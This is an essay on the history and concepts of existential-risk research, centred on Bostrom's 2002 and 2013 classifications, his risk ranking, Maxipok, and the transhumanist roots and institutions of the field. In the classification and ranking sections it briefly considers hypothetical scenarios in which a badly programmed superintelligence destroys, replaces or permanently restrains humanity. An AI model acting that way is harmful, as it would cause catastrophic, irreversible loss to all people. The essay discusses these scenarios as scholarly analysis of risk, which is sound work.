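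### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases self-copying machines that consume the biosphere |
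| Crunch | Human life continues but can never reach posthumanity | A stable world government stops technological progress, as in *Brave New World* |
| Shriek | People reach posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One mind, copied into a computer, makes itself far more intelligent than everyone else and stops them from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything of value | Competition eliminates those who spend resources on anything unproductive |

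The classes describe outcomes, but within each class Bostrom listed causes, so one cause can appear several times. A badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if it destroys humankind and a shriek if it builds a poor posthuman world. In a note to the list of crunches, he considered a third possibility, in which the machine holds humanity back indefinitely. This would not be a shriek only if the machine were too limited to count as posthuman itself. (The note calls this case a possible "whimper", surely a slip for "crunch".)

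Bostrom's definition of a bang also fails to cover a case he listed as one, a superintelligence that kills every human being. The definition requires Earth-originating intelligent life to die out, but the machine would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. The case still meets his general definition of an existential risk if the machine's future is worth very little, but then it belongs among the shrieks.

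The whimper takes the longest to explain, and Bostrom gave it an eleven-step appendix, which he described as suggestive and not a rigorous proof. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve far faster than people do. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", Bostrom's word for activities that we value but that don't help a mind compete. Others would put everything into growth. If both groups started equal, and the hobbyists' resources grew by 9% in each generation and the others' by 10%, the others would have more than 9,000 times as much after a thousand generations.

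In this example the hobbyists keep getting richer, even though their share of the total shrinks almost to nothing. Bostrom thought this could happen if property rights were almost perfectly secure, and that it might or might not count as a whimper. If stronger competitors could take what they wanted, the hobbyists would die out, and the survivors might not be conscious. A society could tax the others to support its hobbyists, but it would lose ground to any society that didn't. Bostrom concluded that humanity might need a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

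Bostrom's remedy for whimpers, a world government strong enough to control evolution permanently, is also one of his causes of crunches and shrieks. Such a government could cause a crunch by stopping progress for ever, or a shriek by allowing only the kind of posthuman life that its founders approved of.

### The ranking of bangs

Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

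1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered virus or other organism
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom listed deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because replicators seemed easier to build than defences against them, and hard to ban. Even a good defence against terrorists might not prevent war. He cited Mark Gubrud's argument that nanotechnology would give rival states strong reasons to build up weapons and to strike first. Yudkowsky had recommended Gubrud's paper to the Extropians in 1999. Bostrom put accidents five places lower because engineers could avoid them with precautions like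 those in the Foresight Guidelines.

Bostrom was unsure whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but thought this uncertainty was enough to make it an existential risk. He also observed that the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained, so a future arms race could produce bigger arsenals than the Cold War did.

Asteroids came near the end of Bostrom's list because large impacts are rare. He reported that a body at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and he thought one would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres wide to kill everybody. Global warming came last because he hoped people would have the technology to counteract it before it became dangerous. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and several other natural events as too unlikely.

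Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, and no calculation supports it. The seventh place, given to unforeseen dangers, is particularly hard to justify, because ranking them below engineered viruses requires knowing something about the probability of dangers that nobody has imagined.

Bostrom also used the ranking to argue that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries come from advanced civilisation itself, since human activities topped all four lists. That adds little, because he had chosen the order. His better argument is that humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years. If those dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about two in a billion, compared with about 14% at a risk of 0.1% per century. Selection effects weaken this argument, as he acknowledged, but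 humanity has no comparable record of surviving nanotechnology or superintelligence.

### Survival without progress

In one kind of crunch, which Bostrom called "technological arrest", the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult for humanity to make. In the best case, wars end, nobody goes hungry, and a billion people live with roughly the technology of 2002 until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now.

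The first half of Bostrom's definition doesn't apply, because intelligent life continues for as long as the planet can support it. The second half does apply if human potential includes posthuman lives, which these people and their descendants will never have. On the grid, the loss is global and terminal, even though nobody in this world might feel that anything has gone wrong. A conventional world war that killed tens of millions of people would be only endurable, since humanity could recover and go on developing. Under this scheme, then, a billion peaceful years without progress is a worse kind of outcome than such a war followed by progress.

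The number of lives at stake can lead to the same conclusion. A billion people for a billion years is 10¹⁸ years of life. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that biological humans could live at least 10³⁴ years in total if they spread through the reachable universe. The peaceful world would then achieve only one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible years of life, even if life elsewhere was no better than life on Earth. This comparison will not persuade someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing.

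The meaning of "potential" is also unclear here. If the laws of nature make posthumanity impossible, humanity never had that potential and can't lose it. Technological arrest is a disaster only if some civilisation in our position could have made the transition. Bostrom gave the scenario a single sentence and did not draw this distinction. He also concluded that without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil. This follows from his definition and isn't evidence of how dangerous a simpler life would be in the ordinary sense.

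Bostrom also considered whether a long delay could be a disaster. If a desirable posthuman world must include many of the people alive today, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would count as a shriek, because almost all of them would be dead. In a note, he added that the 150,000 deaths each day would then be part of a disaster already under way. Yudkowsky had used the same figure in 1996 as a reason to hurry. Bostrom declined to settle the question, although the answer determines how much delay people should accept for the sake of safety.

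### Why put these dangers in one category?

Bostrom gave several reasons for treating existential risks as a special category. The first, which he and other transhumanists had already given in 1999, is that people can't learn to manage such risks by trial and error. Another is that human instincts and institutions developed through experience with smaller disasters, so they may not respond strongly enough to a much larger one.

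Another reason is that protection against extinction is a global public good, which means everyone benefits from it, including those who don't pay. Suppose a programme would cost $10 billion and be worth $100 billion to people now alive. A country with 4% of the world's population would receive about $4 billion of the benefit, so it would have no selfish reason to pay for the programme alone. Bostrom therefore wanted countries to share the costs.

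Future generations would benefit too, but they can't contribute. How much their interests add to the case depends on whether we count future benefits as much as present ones or discount them, counting them for less the later they come. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now.

These reasons don't apply equally to every danger on Bostrom's list. He noted that smaller impacts help scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids, and in 2013 he wrote that any country with a space industry could build a defence that protected the whole world from them. Most of the reasons would also apply to a nuclear war that killed two billion people and left the rest able to recover. Trial and error would be an appalling way to prevent that war, and preventing it is a global public good. Only the permanent loss to future generations clearly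 separates existential risks from other enormous catastrophes, so readers who care less about that loss have less reason to treat existential risks as a separate category, as Bostrom did.

The category was still useful for planning. Within a few paragraphs, Bostrom recommended more money for mapping asteroids, a public watchdog to review hazardous physics experiments in advance, and better monitoring of epidemics. He also proposed measures that would help with several dangers, such as closer international cooperation and differential technological development. He said he had nothing to add to the vast existing literature on nuclear war.

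### The 25% estimate

Bostrom considered the particular dangers and the indirect arguments (the doomsday argument, the Great Filter and the simulation argument). He then gave his subjective opinion that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He assigned no probabilities to the individual dangers, so readers can't derive the figure from the ranking.

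Bostrom's 25% estimate also has no end date. Leslie's 30% covered the next five centuries, and in 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk at 10–20% for this century alone. A 25% risk over all future time could be more optimistic than either, depending on how the risk is spread over time. The missing date matters less for his main claim, because he thought even a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

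Bostrom warned that intuitions about the future may suffer from a "good-story bias". People see many films in which heroes repel invading monsters, and hardly any in which humanity dies out suddenly and nothing replaces it, so sudden extinction may seem less realistic than it is. He found mixed evidence on how well people judge ordinary risks. Many people overestimate their own abilities (94% of the sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleagues), but some research suggested that the public judges common risks fairly well. The bias could also have affected his own ranking, since a terrorist with a swarm of tiny robots makes a better story than a new strain of disease.

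### Maxipok

Bostrom ended with a rule of thumb he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose a charity can either cure a disease that kills ten million people or reduce the risk of an existential disaster from 20% to 19.9%. Under Maxipok, the charity should choose the second project, even if the cure is certain to work, unless the cure would reduce the risk by more.

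Bostrom also considered maximin, the decision rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He argued that it is useless for existential risks because the worst case is always extinction. Whatever we do, we can't rule out that a disaster in a distant galaxy is already on its way to destroy us. Under maximin, our choices would differ only in how much we enjoyed ourselves before extinction, so the rule implies that we should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

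Maxipok also differs from maximising expected value because it treats all okay outcomes as equal. If one policy offered a 90% chance of a barely acceptable future and another an 89% chance of a wonderful one, someone following Maxipok would choose the first. That seems wrong if the wonderful future is much better, and Bostrom admitted that the rule was not absolute, since people have moral aims besides preventing disaster. He thought it was useful mainly because people often choose projects that make them feel good, and reducing existential risk is too abstract to feel very rewarding.

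In 2002 Bostrom supported the rule by saying that the loss would be enormous, and in 2013 he added figures. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to at least 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the benefit of saving a million people for certain. The calculation assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one and that the value of lives can be added up. He described both assumptions as simplifications.

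### The network in the references

Bostrom's 104 references show which writers he drew on. In the table below, a work counts as Bostrom's own if he is among its authors. Another work belongs to the transhumanist and Foresight group if at least one of its authors wrote or worked in those circles, if one of their organisations published or presented it, or if it is about molecular nanotechnology. The rest are grouped by subject.

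| Group | Works | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist and Foresight circles, apart from Bostrom | 30 | Nanotechnology, machine intelligence, the Great Filter |
| Bostrom, alone or with others | 15 | Selection effects, superintelligence, transhumanism |
| Natural science and engineering | 16 | Asteroids, cosmology, particle physics, viruses |
| Risk research | 11 | Risk perception, the precautionary principle |
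| Academic philosophy | 9 | Probability, ethics, extinction |
| Everything else | 23 | Psychology, economics, journalism, fiction |

The transhumanist and Foresight group is the largest, with 30 of the 104 works (29%), or 43% if all of Bostrom's own works are included. Most of his don't fit there comfortably, because they are about probability and selection effects and appeared in journals such as *Mind* and *Synthese*. The group's size also depends heavily on the sorting rule. Eight of the 30 works are by Robin Hanson, including papers on health care and self-deception that an economist with no interest in transhumanism could have written. Transhumanist, cryonics or Foresight organisations published only 12 of the 104 works.

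He used these sources unevenly, which the totals don't show. In the entries on deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and on superintelligence, he cited only transhumanist and Foresight writers and himself. He cited only Leslie's book for nuclear war, and nothing for natural disease or runaway warming. The list contains no paper on nuclear winter and nothing by Asimov, Schell or Parfit. He cited Leslie's *The End of the World* and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* most often, in six places each.

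Bostrom thanks 19 people in the acknowledgements, 13 for comments and 6 for discussions. At least six belonged to transhumanist or Foresight circles: Robert Freitas, Mark Gubrud, Robin Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, Amara Angelica, who edited Ray Kurzweil's website, and the transhumanist organiser Mike Treder. Three were philosophers (Leslie, Keith DeRose and Peter Singer), two worked in physics or astronomy (Ken Olum and Milan Ćirković), and one was Bill Joy. The other seven are harder to place, though two, Curt Adams and Barbara Lamar, seem to have posted to the Extropians' list. None of the first twelve specialised in risk research, epidemiology or the climate.

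Bostrom brought nuclear war and disease into the same scheme as nanotechnology, apparently without much help from the people who studied nuclear war or disease. Citations and acknowledgments are imperfect evidence of influence, since writers can forget where they first met an idea and also cite works that didn't change their thinking.

### The 2013 revision

In *The concept of existential risk*, Bostrom (2011) offered an "improved classification scheme", and he published the finished version in the journal *Global Policy* in March 2013. The new definition refers to "premature" extinction and to the loss of potential for "desirable" development. He also enlarged the grid, so that scope runs from one person to almost all future generations and severity from imperceptible to "crushing". An existential risk has to be crushing for nearly every generation to come, which makes explicit the long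 timespan that the word "global" had only implied.

The biggest change was to the four classes:

| 2002 | 2013 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | Extinction counts only if it comes before technological maturity |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Humanity fails to reach technological maturity, where the old class referred to posthumanity |
| Shrieks | Flawed realisation | The class also includes good beginnings that are bound to decay |
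| Whimpers | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination | The class depends on whether the decay was unavoidable from the start |

Bostrom used "technological maturity" to mean a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. This definition solves the puzzle about technological arrest. If posthumanity is impossible, a civilisation that has developed everything feasible is mature and has not stagnated. The peaceful world with the technology of 2002 would still count as a disaster, because much more was possible. Bostrom expected a mature civilisation to be able to modify human biology and build superintelligent minds, so the new term covers much of what the old one did.

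He also defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. This removes the inconsistency about superintelligence, but it has the odd result that if an intelligent machine killed every person and then developed advanced technology of its own, "human extinction" in his sense would not have happened. The case would probably fall under flawed realisation, the category in which he put a future where unconscious machines replace people.

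Bostrom's 2013 scheme also separates facts from values more clearly. In 2002 he wrote that extinction should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist, but in 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that turned out to be for the best. He described extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive categories, whereas calling a future flawed or ruined requires deciding what would have made it good.

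## How much of the field's origin is owed to transhumanists?

SJ Beard has co-written two histories of the study of existential risk, with different starting points. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and credit transhumanism and total utilitarianism with drawing it together. Beard and Bronson find its "true foundation" among scientists and philosophers who worked during and just after the Second World War. Rachel Bronson ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which some of those scientists had founded. Both accounts can be true, since people may study a danger for decades before anyone builds a field around it, but they differ greatly in how much credit transhumanists receive. The historian Thomas Moynihan starts much earlier, in the Enlightenment.

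### The Enlightenment account

Moynihan wrote *X-Risk* (2020), a history of how people came to realise that humanity could go extinct. In an interview with the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus, he argued that before the modern era people could not even think about it. Most assumed that nothing valuable could be lost for good. He divides the history into four phases:

| Period | What people believed |
|---|---|
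| Until the 1600s | Value is indestructible, and a world without minds is unthinkable |
| 1600s to 1800s | Disasters can destroy planets, but humans will live on or reappear elsewhere |
| 1800s to 1950 | Much of the universe may be lifeless |
| Since 1950 | If so, the survival of people on Earth could matter enormously |

Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast summary, gives some of the evidence. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see was inhabited. The naturalist John Ray noticed that some fossils matched no known species, but supposed the creatures still lived in unexplored regions. Geologists and fossil hunters gradually made Ray's explanation hard to believe, and probability theory let people reason about disasters that had never happened. By the 1770s, according to Moynihan, people were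 calculating the odds of a comet hitting the Earth, and some were suggesting ways to deflect one.

Nobody could have studied human extinction without these discoveries. But by 1950 educated people everywhere knew about them, including the scientists who went on to study bombs, asteroids and pollution separately. So the Enlightenment can't explain why these subjects came together around 2000, or why so many of the people who combined them were transhumanists. Moynihan doesn't claim it can, and he credits Bostrom and others with supplying a "rigorous analytic framework" around the turn of the millennium.

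His history makes the transhumanists look less original. According to Hear This Idea, people realised that humanity might end early at the same time as they realised it might build a far better future. If that is right, people held these hopes and fears together long before the Extropians, who attached them to particular machines.

Moynihan was working with the Future of Humanity Institute when he gave the interview, and he said openly that he wants history to change present priorities. Someone with that aim may be tempted to present the institute's research as the natural outcome of the Enlightenment.

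In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018), then a doctoral student in politics, looked at the field from outside. Hecker agrees that Bostrom developed the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s, but argues that the field seems new only by its own practical standards. Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders had written about modern technology and human agency in the decades after the Second World War. Hecker complains that existential risk researchers make little use of political theory or its history. If so, these three philosophers can have had little influence on the field's origin, even if they had similar worries.

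### Tonn, Rees and Posner

Several authors outside the movement wrote about extinction or surveyed many dangers at about the same time, which is better evidence against the transhumanists' importance. In a 2009 passage that Hecker quotes, Bostrom counted "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risks in recent years. The paper was his own. The books, none of them by a transhumanist, were John Leslie's *The End of the World*, Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) and Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004).

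Bruce Tonn, an American policy researcher, came to the subject through planning. In 1986 he proposed that planners look 500 years ahead, and in 1991 he suggested amending the American constitution to create a "Court of Generations" that would protect people not yet born. In 2009 he concluded that people may impose only an extraordinarily low risk of extinction on later generations. He argued from duties such as fairness and keeping future options open, and his argument did not depend on posthumans. Tonn's work shows that someone could reach the subject from public policy, but he published this analysis of extinction seven years after Bostrom's paper, so it is weak evidence that planners would have created the field first.

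Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, covered nuclear war, engineered disease, self-copying machines, asteroids, climate change, accelerator accidents and the doomsday argument. He worried most about what a few people could do with biotechnology, by malice or by mistake, and bet $1,000 that one such event would cause a million casualties by 2020. He thought civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value but grant that it attracted attention from scholars and the public.

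Rees's estimate also doesn't measure existential risk as Bostrom defined it. A collapse of civilisation in 2080 would count in Rees's estimate even if civilisation recovered by 2500, but Bostrom would have called such a disaster endurable. Elsewhere in the book Rees came closer to Bostrom's concern with lost potential, arguing that events in this century might decide whether the distant future contains ever more complex life or only lifeless matter.

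Posner, an American federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, concentrated on asteroids, accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism, and gave less space to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. He concluded that governments and lawyers were neglecting all these risks, and wanted cost-benefit analysis to guide the response. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he thought conservative. At that figure, a collider with a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth has an expected cost of $60 million a year, so its research would have to be worth at least that much.

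He also ran the calculation backwards. Suppose a government could prevent all asteroid impacts for $6 million a year and refuses to pay more. If an impact would cost $600 trillion, the government is behaving as if the annual chance were no higher than about 1 in 100 million. Officials can then compare that implied probability with astronomers' estimates. The same method can be used to compare dangers of every kind, and no part of it comes from transhumanism.

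Posner did not build his book on Bostrom's concept. He wrote about catastrophes, above all those that could kill everyone, and had no category for a peaceful world that never becomes posthuman. His $600 trillion figure also leaves out nearly all the future people who make up most of the total in Bostrom's calculations. Posner's reasons for action would therefore appeal to many readers who reject Bostrom's.

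These books partly depended on transhumanist writing, though. Rees discussed Drexler's replicators and Bill Joy's article, which relied on enthusiasts for the technology. Posner also wrote about replicators, and Leslie's phrase "grey goo" came from Drexler's circle. Without transhumanist writing, all three books could still have covered war, disease and asteroids, but they would have contained much less about nanotechnology and superintelligence.

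No research group formed around any of these books soon after it appeared, either. Posner remained a judge and Rees an astronomer, and Rees did not help to found a centre until nine years after his book.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom had an institute within three years of publishing his paper. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book on people who work to prevent catastrophes, describes how Bostrom got a small part of it. He heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute lore, he also won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom no longer remembers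 which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013, so this part of the story is second-hand anecdote.

Bostrom's first hires included Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian. Sandberg later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he calls an epitaph and admits is biased. He recalls that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that the institute began with none of these. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

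For the first few years the institute's main subject was the ethics of human enhancement. The European Union paid for a project on it from 2006 to 2008, in which the Oxford researchers studied ways to improve memory and thinking. Sandberg writes that they produced what the funders required while protecting time for the questions that really interested them. So transhumanists supplied arguments about extinction, and one of their favourite subjects also helped support the institute while research on extinction was still hard to fund.

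### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

In July 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The institute held a conference on the same subject that year. Sandberg considers the book and the conference milestones in building an academic community, and the book's contents support him. Twenty-five people wrote its chapters and Rees wrote the foreword, which matches the 26 experts advertised on the Future of Humanity Institute's web page for the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

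Six of those 25 authors came from transhumanist or nanotechnology circles: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association, and the nanotechnology writers Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder. They wrote six of the 22 chapters.

| Part of the book | Chapters | Chapters by these six |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | Bostrom, with Ćirković |
| Background and methods | 8 | Hughes on apocalyptic movements; Yudkowsky on biased judgement |
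| Risks from nature | 3 | None |
| Risks from unintended consequences | 5 | Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence; Hanson on social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | 5 | Phoenix and Treder on nanotechnology |

Specialists in war and disease, largely missing from Bostrom's 2002 references, contributed to the book. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control expert, wrote the chapter on nuclear war, and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote about pandemics. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who had helped review the safety of the Brookhaven collider in 1999, wrote about accelerator disasters, and Posner wrote about public policy. The transhumanists still wrote about the two technologies that had always interested them most, but left the older dangers to specialists.

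Most of these specialists did not have to accept Bostrom's concept of existential risk to take part. Bostrom and Ćirković's *Introduction* (2008) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, and it counts ten million deaths as enough. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk had excluded disasters of that size unless they did permanent damage. The looser category probably made the book possible, because an epidemiologist can write about a plague that kills fifty million people without asking what it would do to humanity's potential.

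Rees's *Foreword* (2008) begins with the point that the Sun is less than halfway through its life. Rees says that humans are not the culmination of evolution. Many transhumanists would agree, but Rees reached that conclusion by thinking about how long the Earth will stay habitable.

### Cambridge and effective altruism

Rees also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. According to the encyclopedia entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, the other two founders were the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. None of the three was a leader of organised transhumanism. But reading Yudkowsky had made Tallinn concerned about artificial intelligence, and the centre's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the Oxford institute's administrator. Sandberg calls the two organisations siblings.

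Effective altruism then brought in much more money. Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of the Oxford institute's funding came from the school that Martin had endowed, and the rest came equally from private donors and Amlin, a reinsurance company. The amounts he lists total a little over £4 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruist ideas, granted the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together these grants were more than three times the earlier total, though much of the second stayed unspent. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff.

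The money also went to other organisations. Beard and Torres list the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute (2014) and a centre for safe artificial intelligence at Berkeley (2016) among those the movement helped to found. They thought that a large portion of the field's researchers in the period up to 2020, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists who gave priority to the far future.

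This growth owes something to transhumanists, even though effective altruism began with global poverty. The two movements shared people from the start, and effective altruists first learned from transhumanists some of what they brought to the field. In 2009 Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, who was one of Bostrom's early recruits, set up a charity whose members give away a tenth of their income. The blog *Overcoming Bias*, which Beard and Torres associate with effective altruism, began at the institute in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its best-known writers.

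By 2018 the field was larger than the original network. Hecker listed 14 institutes concerned with existential risk, three of which had leading transhumanists among their founders: the Oxford institute, Yudkowsky's (by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom set up with Hughes.

### The closure at Oxford, and the field in 2026

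In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. It declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023 and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Ough, thought the institute had constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. The university said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and that the institute had contributed to an "emerging field".

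In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, because he had learned that Emile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a prominent critic, had found it. The email can't have caused the institute's dispute with the university, which had frozen hiring more than two years earlier, though it presumably didn't help the institute's standing. It matters to readers of the field's histories because Torres also co-wrote the account that gives transhumanists the most credit, and crediting them with the field's origin can also be a way for critics to discredit the field.

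The work continued after the closure. The institute's largest team, on the governance of artificial intelligence, had already left Oxford in 2021 and become an independent organisation. At Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is one of three research centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2026. The centre's director, according to that institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae*, is a political theorist known for critical studies of game theory. An undated staff list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, includes an assistant professor of global risk and resilience who works on health security. An assistant professorship is an ordinary academic job, whereas Bostrom's staff at Oxford had to accept temporary contracts.

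The field's best-known transhumanist institute has closed, while a centre with broader leadership is still open. However, two universities are too few to show how the whole field is doing.

### Which year did the field begin?

Four years have some claim to be the field's beginning. Here is how much of what a field needs existed in each:

| | 1996: Leslie's book | 1998: transhumanist association; "The Great Filter" | 2002: Bostrom's paper | 2005: Oxford institute |
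|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared name | No | No | Proposed | In a small circle |
| Shared definition | No | No | Proposed | In a small circle |
| Common methods | Doomsday argument; a rough total risk | The Great Filter as well | Classification and Maxipok as well | The same |
| Mutual citation | Very little | Mostly discussion by email | Largely one network | Starting to widen |
| Paid posts | None | None | None | Bostrom and three researchers |

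The weakest candidate is 1998. The World Transhumanist Association had many aims besides preventing extinction, and Hanson's essay, though important, offered one argument and no general scheme. Leslie's book has a better claim because it covered more dangers than anything from 1998, and he had already estimated the total risk. But nobody took up his scheme and worked on it with him.

Beard and Torres have a good reason to date the first wave from 2002, when the standard definition of existential risk was published. But they call that wave a paradigm, and a paradigm has to belong to a community. Bostrom had proposed one in 2002, but hardly anyone outside his own network was there to share it. In 2005 he could pay a few people to work on it, though they spent much of their time on human enhancement.

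None of the four years meets every criterion. By 2008 there was an institute, a conference and a book in which specialists in volcanoes, nuclear weapons and machine intelligence all wrote about global catastrophe, so 2002 is best seen as the year the field was proposed and 2008 as the first year it recognisably existed. How much credit transhumanists get depends on the year chosen. Dating the field to 1996 credits a philosopher with no interest in becoming posthuman, while dating it to 2002 gives most of the credit to Bostrom and his friends. With 2008, the credit is shared between the transhumanists who organised the project and the others who wrote most of the chapters.

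### What would have happened without them?

Any answer is a judgement, because nobody can know how the 1990s would have gone without the Extropians. Some of the field would almost certainly exist without them. NASA was looking for asteroids, climate scientists had studied nuclear winter, and epidemiologists would have prepared for pandemics whether or not anyone called these existential risks. Leslie's survey came from philosophy, and Posner's from law and economics. In 1984, Parfit had given the moral argument for treating extinction as uniquely bad, and effective altruists who read him could have drawn the conclusion themselves.

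Some university would probably have opened a centre for global catastrophes by about 2015, though this is less certain. Rees had the standing to start one, and climate change and new diseases were making such work easier to justify. The centre's researchers would probably have thought in terms of deaths and collapsed societies. They might have studied famine and failing states more than Bostrom did, and they would have had little reason to classify a prosperous, unchanging world as a disaster.

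Without transhumanists, the Oxford institute would probably not have existed in anything like the same form. Martin's money would still have gone to Oxford, but it took somebody with Bostrom's interests to ask for a share of it to study the whole future of humanity. Much of the credit may belong to Bostrom himself, who had read Leslie closely and later lodged in Parfit's house. But transhumanists gave him people to argue with while he was still a student, a journal that would print a paper about grey goo and simulated universes, and his first colleague. The journal may have mattered least. In 2007 the mainstream journal *Risk Analysis* published an article by Jason Matheny on reducing the risk of extinction, so Bostrom might have found another publisher if he had been willing to wait.

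Without transhumanists, the field would probably differ most in how it treats artificial intelligence. I. J. Good described runaway machine intelligence in 1965, but few academics did anything about it for decades. Yudkowsky was working on the problem full-time by 2001. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Sandberg remembers that many of the institute's topics once drew "sneers of derision". As machines improved, computer scientists would surely have started to worry about them anyway, but perhaps ten years later, and they might have treated the problem as a branch of engineering with no connection to asteroids or plagues.

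## Does the concept depend on transhumanist values?

Transhumanists could have invented the concept of existential risk without making it depend on their values, so we can't use its history to judge whether it is sound. Statisticians still use methods that Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, invented in the 1920s, and anyone can use them correctly without sharing his views on eugenics.

We can still use the concept's history to decide where to look for hidden assumptions. Bostrom relied on his own judgement when he ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above natural disease, and readers may reasonably ask who influenced that judgement. Some of his assumptions are easy to see. He defined a "crunch", one of his four classes of existential disaster, as a future in which people survive but never become posthuman. Someone who sees no value in posthumans has no reason to call that a disaster.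 Critics have since found other contested values in the concept, and its supporters have tried to define it without them.

### Counting the lives that might be lost

Bostrom set out the moral argument most fully a year after he published his definition. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that the stars give off energy nobody uses, which an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He then estimated how many lives we lose by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

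1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could get about 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If each simulated life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

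He also gave a lower figure that does not assume people could live inside computers. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom wrote that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". A utilitarian might instead put speeding up technology first, but he argued that any delay we could cause would last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose people will live among the stars for a billion years. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time, which is as bad as a one-point rise in the chance that they never get there. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

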